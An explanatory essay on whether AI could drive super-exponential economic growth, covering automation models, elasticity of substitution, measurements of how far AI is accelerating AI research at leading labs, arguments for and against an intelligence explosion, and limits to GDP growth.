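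The second projection assumes that all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, so they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and is nearly 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. This is more a thought experiment than a forecast, since it has American incomes already growing 4.2 percent a year in 2020.

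Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, with 1 as the threshold for super-exponential growth. A rough version is

(improvement of people + rate of automation ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of total output

For the first projection this is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 1, and their full calculation gives 0.95. For the second it is about 2. The first economy is just short of the threshold, so its growth would eventually level off at 19 percent a year, but only after more than a century. If σ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the rough formula would give 1.3 and growth would accelerate without limit.

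Crossing the threshold would make little difference in this century, however. A simplified equation in the paper's appendix puts the singularity about 170 years away for a feedback strength of 1.3 and initial growth of 2 percent. That is probably too soon, because the same equation gives 23 years for the computer projection, while the full simulation gives almost 40. Jones and Tonetti likewise find that growth looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or never do the last 3 percent.

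Projected growth has become slightly faster since March. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13 percent by 2040 in the second projection, which he now calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". σ seems to have come down to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July post on an investment blog. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the newest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

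One result reported that month also fits a σ of 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes Jones and Tonetti as finding that a tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68 percent. At a σ of 0.3, the loss would be 39 percent. A σ as low as 0.2 therefore implies a very fragile economy. Neely's real-world example is a faulty router at a radio facility in Arkansas, which stopped flights across the United States that November. Such losses are usually brief because people find ways around a broken step, which makes tasks more replaceable over months or years than on the first day.

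Jones himself doesn't think weak links rule out a large acceleration. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on AI, he says growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes almost all weak links. According to the translation, Jones has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the essay.

### Bottlenecks inside research

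Research also has bottlenecks. Charles Jones observes that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) examines what share of research costs goes to tasks that AI can do, and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research itself.

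By Tadepalli's formula, research effort can reach at most human researchers ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ)), which shows how tight such bottlenecks can be. The next table applies this formula with σ at 0.3 and an unlimited number of AI copies. Its last column gives the eventual gain in technology when r is 0.32.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | Research effort multiplied by | Eventual gain in technology |
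|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 1.2 | 7% |
| 50 percent | 2.7 | 37% |
| 90 percent | 27 | 186% |

When σ was 1, the share in the first row was enough for runaway growth. Here it has about the same effect as hiring one more researcher for every five. All three rows show level effects, which do not permanently raise the growth rate.

Experiments may also be a bottleneck, because they need computing power. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the input to AI research, according to the estimate behind Ho and Whitfill's correction. If its supply were fixed and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers were 0.5, an unlimited number of researchers would raise research effort by only 50 percent. If σ were above 1, adding researchers could raise research effort without limit.

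Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies. Their first model, which treats all research computing power alike, suggests that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips would not stop an acceleration. Their second model, which accounts for realistic experiments needing more computing power as the best models get larger, suggests that the two can hardly replace each other. The result is inconclusive, and it is hard to see how past data could settle it. Companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so there is little record of what happens when one grows a thousandfold and the other stays fixed.

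### The race between automation and scarcity

All the limits so far apply to a given share of automated tasks. Davidson and colleagues' answer is that AI may take over new tasks fast enough to keep growth accelerating, and Tadepalli's formula shows how fast that is. For human tasks not to hold research back, the limit they set has to rise at least as fast as the number of AI copies, which requires

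rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ≥ (1 − σ) × (growth of AI copies − growth of human researchers)

The table shows this as the longest time the human share can take to halve if the number of human researchers grows 4 percent a year.

| σ | Copies grow 3.3-fold a year | Copies grow 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 months | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 10 years |
| 0.61 | 18 months | 12 years |

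If growth itself keeps accelerating, even these times have to keep getting shorter.

At the rate Jones and Tonetti measured for American business, the human share takes 41 years to halve. In the computer industry it takes about 17. Both rates are too slow in every cell of the table. But Tadepalli estimates that progress in AI software alone is halving the human share of AI research about every seven months, which would be fast enough in every cell. That is almost 70 times the rate for American business, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 changes the required speed by less than a factor of two. The disagreement about the pace of automation therefore matters more than the one about σ, although σ gets more attention.

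Neither rate is a reliable guide. Jones and Tonetti's data on industries such as software and computers end in 2017, and their series for private business ends in 2023. Tadepalli's estimate rests on few long tasks and covers AI research, not work in kindergartens or on building sites.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) argues against relying on the past. It responds to an early draft in which AI made output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey does not dispute σ, but he objects that nothing in the draft's model is specific to AI and that a growth economist could have written it ten years ago. For example, the model fixes λ and β at their historical values, although AI might lower β by helping scientists combine earlier discoveries, or raise λ by helping them divide up the search for new ones more efficiently.

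Coey also argues that inventors will concentrate on bottleneck tasks because those are the most profitable to improve, whereas new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks alike. The model does omit this incentive, but firms had it throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so their historical rate already reflects it. He also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model as a third kind of input. This would change less than it seems to, since machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do.

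The lack of a separate feedback loop for AI is more serious. The model has a single stock of ideas for the whole economy, so AI can improve AI only by first raising total output. Jones and Tonetti partly make up for this with fast-improving machines. In their computer projection, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the quality of machines 3.3 times, which falls between the returns of 1 and 5 that Davidson and colleagues use for software and hardware. But research grows only as fast as output, so all the effects come later. Coey admits that extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

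Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth depends on, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post's main evidence is METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which it extends from software to physical work. That is a big step, and Jones gives driverless cars as a counterexample, since they were still spreading slowly more than 20 years after vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US military in 2005.

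The post also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. That holds only if people can expand the supply of whatever becomes scarce next, and the post predicts that energy will limit growth after 2030. If energy made up 5 percent of the economy's costs, its supply could not grow, and σ were 0.3, unlimited robots would raise output no more than 3.6-fold, the same limit as when people did the last 5 percent of the work. However, a country can build power stations faster than it can raise and train a generation of workers.

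## How strong the AI research loop is in 2026

AI companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI helps their own researchers. These measurements are more direct evidence on the research loop than results from a handful of long test tasks. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues set out a test for such evidence, which is whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of chips and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Researchers can apply this test without a list of the tasks AI can do or a value for σ.

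### Following one extra point around the loop

The test multiplies three responses.

1. Research effort responds to AI capability, because better models help researchers more.
2. Software efficiency responds to research effort. This response is the return to research, r.
3. AI capability responds to software efficiency, because better training methods produce a better model on the same chips.

If the product is above 1, an improvement in AI comes back around the loop larger than it started.

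Cunningham and colleagues measure a model's capability by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point is a little under four weeks of progress.

They put r at about 1. For the third response they use 6.5, the number of points a model gains when its training computing power is multiplied by about 2.7. They assume that more efficient software helps just as much as more computing power, so software has to become about 15 percent more efficient to add one point (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15). With r at 1, this takes 15 percent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to raise the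 company's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

Nobody has measured that first response properly, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

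At 9 percent, the product of the three responses is about 0.56. One extra point leads to another 0.56 points, then 0.32, then 0.18, and the gains fade.

### The evidence behind the 9 percent

The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. In July 2025, METR had reported that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down. Its 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

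Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The table shows what each figure would imply if it measured research effort and the whole gain came from the same 16 points.

| Reported gain | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (METR survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2-fold (METR survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 |
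| 4-fold (Anthropic survey) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 8-fold (lines of code) | 13% | 0.84 |

Even the most generous row falls short of 1. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, since engineers who can produce code with little effort will write more code of little value. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research. If coding took half of an engineer's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the bottleneck is not strict or that much of the extra code adds little. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's argument favoured the second explanation, saying that teams test more ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

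These figures also cover only people's work, which is just part of the input to research. If researchers account for a third of that input and computing power for the rest, as earlier estimates suggest, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. The gain per point then drops to 3 percent.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, notes that Anthropic's surveys put the speedup in coding at 1.25-fold and, seven months later, at fourfold. At the usual pace of 14 points a year, models gain about eight points in seven months, so the speedup would have grown by about 14 percent per point. The true figure is probably lower, because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second survey, scored above Anthropic's trend. Still, if staff exaggerate by about the same amount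 each time, the gain per point is rising.

In tests, recent models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared Claude models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

METR has also measured how agents' progress changes as spending on them rises. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. Agents found their first improvements far more cheaply, but found almost nothing more after a few thousand dollars of spending. The evidence is thin because it comes from one agent run on one problem, but it suggests that agents exhaust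 the easiest gains quickly.

### How much the other two numbers matter

The conclusion depends just as much on r. Cunningham and colleagues base r on an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, as research effort does, but they also cite other estimates of efficiency growth. If research effort still triples each year, those estimates change the threshold as follows.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Gain per point needed |
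|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9 percent would be enough, and the break-even point is about a sevenfold improvement a year. The tenfold estimate covers everything developers do to improve a model, so it can't be dismissed as the wrong measure.

Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while software still improves threefold, r is about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 23 percent.

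The value of 6.5 could be too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, because many past software improvements helped mainly in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only up to the size of the training run. Capability would then stop rising soon after the supply of chips did. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods for large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods.

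### What OpenAI's agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a research organisation in which AI agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for each day of human labour. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

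A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It estimated how often agents, without any human help, finished the research tasks that staff gave them.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Performance varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. The mix of tasks also changed during the year. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that researchers may have learned what to delegate. If so, the success rate would have risen even if the models had not improved.

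OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If that is the most they would give up, the remaining 60 percent with agents must be about as productive as the whole team without them, which implies a 1.7-fold speedup. The question was hypothetical, but the implied speedup is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey.

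Interviews suggested that the agents' role was changing. Staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude led, which rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Some of the ratings came from Claude itself. Taken at face value, 26 percent would add about 0.26 to the total, which must exceed 1 to meet Davidson and colleagues' condition.

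### Anthropic's progress at twice the old speed

Unlike completion rates and surveys, which measure the work that goes into research, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the results. Over 11 weeks, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

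Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks, so progress on vaguer problems could be slower.

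METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This outlook is more optimistic about AI agents than the results of METR's own NanoGPT experiment, which covered only one narrow problem.

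*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's November forecast, concludes from METR's figures that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. The overall speedup is 1.9, and the forecast attributes 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. With the same share, AI would have made progress 1.24 times as fast if the overall speedup were 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, and 2.6 times as fast if it were 3.

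Speeding up progress 1.7-fold would take much more than a 1.7-fold gain in researchers' productivity. If researchers supply a third of the input to research, they would have to become about five times as productive to raise research effort 1.7-fold.

The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model put the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. One of their methods extrapolates the same quantity that Cunningham and colleagues need, the gain in research productivity per point. Assuming this gain keeps rising in a straight line, the method gives dates between July and December 2027. It uses little data, and its starting point relies on either METR's estimate or Anthropic's surveys.

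### Why faster progress is not yet a self-sustaining loop

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still make progress much faster. Suppose additional chips and staff alone would raise scores by 10 points a year. If the loop has a strength of 0.56, those 10 points lead to another 5.6, then 3.1, and so on, for a total of about 23. Progress eventually becomes 2.3 times as fast and stays that fast for as long as the chips and staff keep growing. A lasting speedup of 1.7 times needs a strength of only 0.41. The loop at Anthropic could be stronger than that, since its later rounds have had little time to take effect, but the speedup alone doesn't establish that its strength is above 1.

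If AI's help stopped growing, the speedup would fade, like any one-time gain in research productivity. Suppose AI makes software research 1.7 times as fast and then never gets better at it, while other research inputs keep tripling each year. Half of the extra speed then disappears in about five months if λ and β are both 1, and in about 17 months if both are 0.3.

Some of the recent speedup also comes from changes that companies can make only once, such as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing power for coding agents. If agents now use 10 percent of that computing power, their share can grow at most another tenfold. An effect can therefore be "due to AI" and still depend on giving AI more chips, which the test holds fixed.

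A completion rate has another limitation, because people still have to do the tasks agents can't finish. Even if agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly and for free, people who moved to the remaining 54 percent could finish it at most 1.9 times as fast, unless extra work on the automated tasks could substitute for some of the rest. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in the models would have to automate enough of those tasks to make the next improvement possible.

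Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which concerns speed rather than self-sustaining growth. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra also warns that superintelligence could follow within a year, but this depends on the acceleration compounding.

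### The data that would settle it

AI companies could publish most of the data the test needs. If they disclosed how much computing power they used to train each model since 2024, researchers could measure how fast software efficiency is improving. That rate also mattered most in Tadepalli's simulations.

Measuring research effort requires knowing how much research spending goes to staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for spending on running agents. OpenAI has published how fast the agents' share of research computing power grew, but not the share itself, so nobody can calculate how much this growth added to total research effort.

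The effect of better models on research is the hardest to measure. A company could record what share of its technical advances came from AI, or give a new model to randomly chosen teams and the previous one to the rest, then compare their progress. It could also randomise how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets, which would show how far one can replace the other, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and with both.

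## How long an acceleration could last

If the research loop inside an AI company passed the threshold of 1, progress would speed up by itself, but that alone would not show how long the acceleration would last. The standard equations imply that it would continue until it reached a singularity. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from the form of the equations, and that acceleration without a singularity is more likely.

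### Between exponential growth and a singularity

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is even slightly larger, A reaches infinity at a finite date. With a difference of 0.01 and a first doubling of one year, that date is about 145 years away.

Ord points out that this gap exists only because the equation uses a power of A. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles:

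growth of A = k log A, or new technology per year = k A log A

Growth now speeds up forever, but A is finite at every date. Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth, because log A itself grows exponentially.

One path reaches infinity and the other doesn't because only the first has doubling times that add up to a finite total. If λ − β is 1, the doublings might take 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, for a total of 24 months. Under the logarithmic equation, they would take closer to 12 months, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4. These times also shrink toward zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. A hundred doublings take about five years and a thousand take about seven and a half.

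In Ord's example, an AI system improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If that pattern continued, the system would never become infinitely capable. Yet for the first 18 months the pattern is identical to one that ends in a singularity, so a rising growth rate is poor evidence that a singularity is coming.

The logarithmic equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned from each other, so that each became slightly more productive as their number grew. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 discussion because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But even weak duplication or falling returns would push growth out of this narrow range. Ord says the possibility would be "something of an interesting footnote", except that the time each improvement takes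 can lead to the same kind of growth far more easily.

### The time one cycle takes

The equations leave out the delay before one improvement can help with the next. Leaving it out is often harmless. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, and a smooth curve describes it well enough. But an AI company has to design, train and deploy a better model before that model can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and it can be months or years.

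Two hypothetical companies each start with an AI whose capability is 10. The first company's improvement cycles always take six months, but each one squares its AI's capability. The second improves its AI by only 10 percent per cycle, but each cycle takes half as long as the one before.

| Cycles completed | Six-month cycles, squaring each time | Halving cycles, 10 percent each time |
|---|---|---|
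| 1 | 100 in month 6 | 11 in month 6 |
| 2 | 10,000 in month 12 | 12.1 in month 9 |
| 4 | 10^16 in month 24 | 14.6 in month 11.25 |
| 10 | 10^1024 in month 60 | 25.9 in month 11.99 |

The first company's numbers become extremely large but stay finite, because it completes only two cycles a year and each makes a finite improvement. The second company completes infinitely many cycles within 12 months, so its AI passes every finite level before the year ends.

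A singularity therefore requires cycles that shrink quickly toward zero. Cycles of 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months, continuing in the same pattern, would shrink too slowly, because their total length would grow without limit. The second company would have to finish its twentieth cycle in about 30 seconds.

### What could shorten the cycle

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how each doubling of chip speed could take less time than the last. If AI did the research behind Moore's Law, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But building chip factories would not speed up as much as the research.

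Software cycles have more room to shrink. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a training time of about three months for a leading model. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model, or train an equally good one in half the time. By Davidson's rough estimate, software has to double five times before software research becomes twice as fast. To make training twice as fast as well, the company has to use a sixth doubling to shorten training runs. Acceleration then takes about 20 percent longer, provided the company can compress the training run. The delay could be much longer if many training steps have to run in sequence.

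Retraining slows an acceleration more if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Davidson's simple simulations, the level of software becomes infinite in 5 months if new methods take effect at once. If AI also needs retraining, this takes 16 months when the first training run lasts 100 days and 10 months when it lasts 30 days.

These simulations still reach infinity because they treat retraining as a continuous process with no minimum cycle length. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. His example cycles range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, to months for a better way to train models, to seconds for rewriting the code around a model.

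Very short improvement cycles don't help much by themselves. An AI that keeps rewriting the code around it may improve for a while, but the gains soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. The slowest essential step therefore limits how fast progress can continue.

If cycles reach a minimum length and each one still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles at a faster exponential rate. Suppose every cycle makes AI 30 percent better, and cycles shorten from 12 months to a minimum of one month. Annual improvement then rises from 1.3-fold to 23-fold and stays there. Growth is super-exponential only while the cycles are getting shorter. Ord finds this path quite plausible and expects growth to level off later as AI approaches some upper limit.

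### Growth spurts

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI hasn't sped up becomes the bottleneck.

In their example, training a model requires two processes, and their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by

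1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

This has the same form as the earlier equation for free software, with σ = 0.5. Suppose each process costs 50 at first, and AI repeatedly halves the cost of the second while nobody improves the first. The last column assumes that the loop starts at a strength of 1.5 and nothing else about it changes.

| Cost of the process AI improves | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Strength of the loop |
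|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The loop weakens because the process that AI improves makes up a shrinking share of the total cost. A single halving brings the loop down to the threshold, and overall efficiency can never more than double. A natural ceiling has a similar effect, for example when code already uses half of a chip's capacity.

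Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, such as making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. But OpenAI's agents mostly failed at complex coding for the software that runs models, which complicates this prediction. Faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025 could be a growth spurt too. METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but a spurt could last longer than that before stalling. If AI then learned to do the neglected part of the work, another spurt could follow.

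### How far software could improve

In the standard models, diminishing returns alone never stop progress, so anyone who believes in an upper limit has to add it as a separate assumption.

Ord lists several possible limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Physical resources are limited because the solar system has one star and expanding beyond it would be slow. Progress could also stop much earlier if silicon chips or neural networks reached their limits and nobody found a replacement.

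Davidson and Houlden try to estimate the limit for software in their Forethought model. A person who learns for 30 years at 10^15 operations a second uses about 10^24 operations. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently as it does.

AI could in principle learn more efficiently than people. A human brain gets far too little data for its size by the standards of AI training, and Davidson and Houlden guess that fixing this could bring a 10- to 100,000-fold gain. Better teaching material might bring a further 3- to 300-fold gain, and freedom from biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain, another 3- to 100-fold. After adding smaller items and allowing for overlap, they place the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first such AI. These gains would come from training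 more capable AI with the same computing power. There is much less room to reach the same capability with less computing power, because a device as weak as a pocket calculator could not think like an expert with any software.

Davidson and Houlden call this range a massive uncertainty. The largest gain they found for a fixed level of performance was 100-fold in three years, and even the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is less than three factors of ten.

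In the model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Acceleration lasts only while r is above 1. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in factors of ten. The model's central value puts the limit 11 factors of ten away, so acceleration would end after a roughly 70-fold improvement. If r starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for almost three-quarters of the way.

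Progress can still be very fast while it is slowing. In the central case, full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast. Across the simulations, with the stock of chips fixed, there is about a 60 percent chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' worth. Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a much higher limit or a fundamentally different kind of AI.

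A lack of training data could end an acceleration early, because much of what people know is not written down. In an article on data bottlenecks, Forethought examines the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages probably would not stop AI progress from accelerating.

Some measures of AI ability can reach infinity even when the ability itself is limited. If an AI fails at one task in 100, then one in 1,000 and then none, the average number of tasks between failures goes from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while its success rate rises only from 99 to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from a few examples or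 coming up with original ideas.

### Why a model with a singularity can still be useful

Ord argues that a model with a singularity can still describe growth well for a time, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a bacterial colony well but fails once the nutrients run out.

On the earlier path, doublings last 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, with a singularity in month 24. Even if no doubling can take less than a month and AI can become at most a million times as capable as at the start, the original model is exactly right for the first four doublings. Those take 22.5 months and make AI 16 times as capable. An exponential curve based on the first doubling would have predicted less than a fourfold improvement by then.

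After month 22.5, AI doubles once a month. At that rate, it would need about 16 more months to approach the upper limit, though it would probably slow down before then. The minimum doubling time therefore limits growth long before the upper limit does, and the predicted singularity never happens. But AI still improves by a factor of tens of thousands in little more than a year.

The main conclusions from the standard models mostly don't depend on a singularity. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition for super-exponential growth, and a fixed delay changes the speed of that growth but not the threshold. Ord's objection applies more to their simulated singularity dates. Cunningham and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote that paper, distinguish an acceleration that sustains itself from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI capabilities reach infinity. They also accept that an acceleration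 under way now need not last, and say that even a temporary one would be notable.

Ord told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI improving AI probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably". He still thinks a constant speedup could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. He suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for training new models, because the strength of the feedback loop at one moment doesn't show how far those cycles will shrink.

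## From faster research to faster growth of the economy

Even if AI made AI research ten times as fast, GDP might not grow any faster. GDP rises when people and firms buy more or better goods and services, so a better model adds to it only by doing work that somebody pays for.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find improvements in AI software, from broad capabilities, which cover the much wider range of paid work in the economy. The research loop needs only narrow capabilities. An agent can change the training code, see within hours whether the model's score improved, and repeat this thousands of times. Nobody can test ways of reorganising a hospital so quickly or so often, and broad capabilities may improve much less as software becomes more efficient. In that case, AI research could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

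AI seems unlikely to improve at AI research alone, since the same general models have so far improved at programming, mathematics and office work together. But most measurements of that improvement come from well-defined tasks, so they could miss a growing gap between performance on work that is easy to check and on work that isn't. An acceleration limited to AI research might also run short of money, because AI companies need revenue from customers to pay for their chips, and most customers don't do AI research.

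Broad capabilities also take time to affect output. An AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but somebody still has to test it, build a factory and persuade carmakers to use it. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, says AI has no economic impact if it "can do amazing things but nobody uses it".

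The speed of adoption can matter as much for the growth rate as the size of the eventual gain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. If AI eventually made the economy 50 percent richer, adoption over five years would add more than 8 percentage points a year to growth, enough to raise it from 2 percent to above 10 percent. Adoption over 20 years would add only 2 points a year.

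### The case against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they call the uncertainty enormous and say they are not making a forecast. Both are academic economists, and the essay gives their personal views. Imas is also Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, according to the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), so he works for a company that benefits from high expectations of AI.

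They advise thinking about levels of income before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7 percent a year, already far above the American norm. An economy growing 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times richer in 15 years and a hundred times richer in 30. Growth would also have to speed up gradually. If it stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, reaching ten times today's income by year 15 would take almost 25 percent a year for the remaining ten.

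This is a good check on careless forecasts but weak evidence about what will happen. People judge which income levels are plausible from their experience of slow growth. In 1870, few Americans would have believed that their descendants would be almost twenty times richer.

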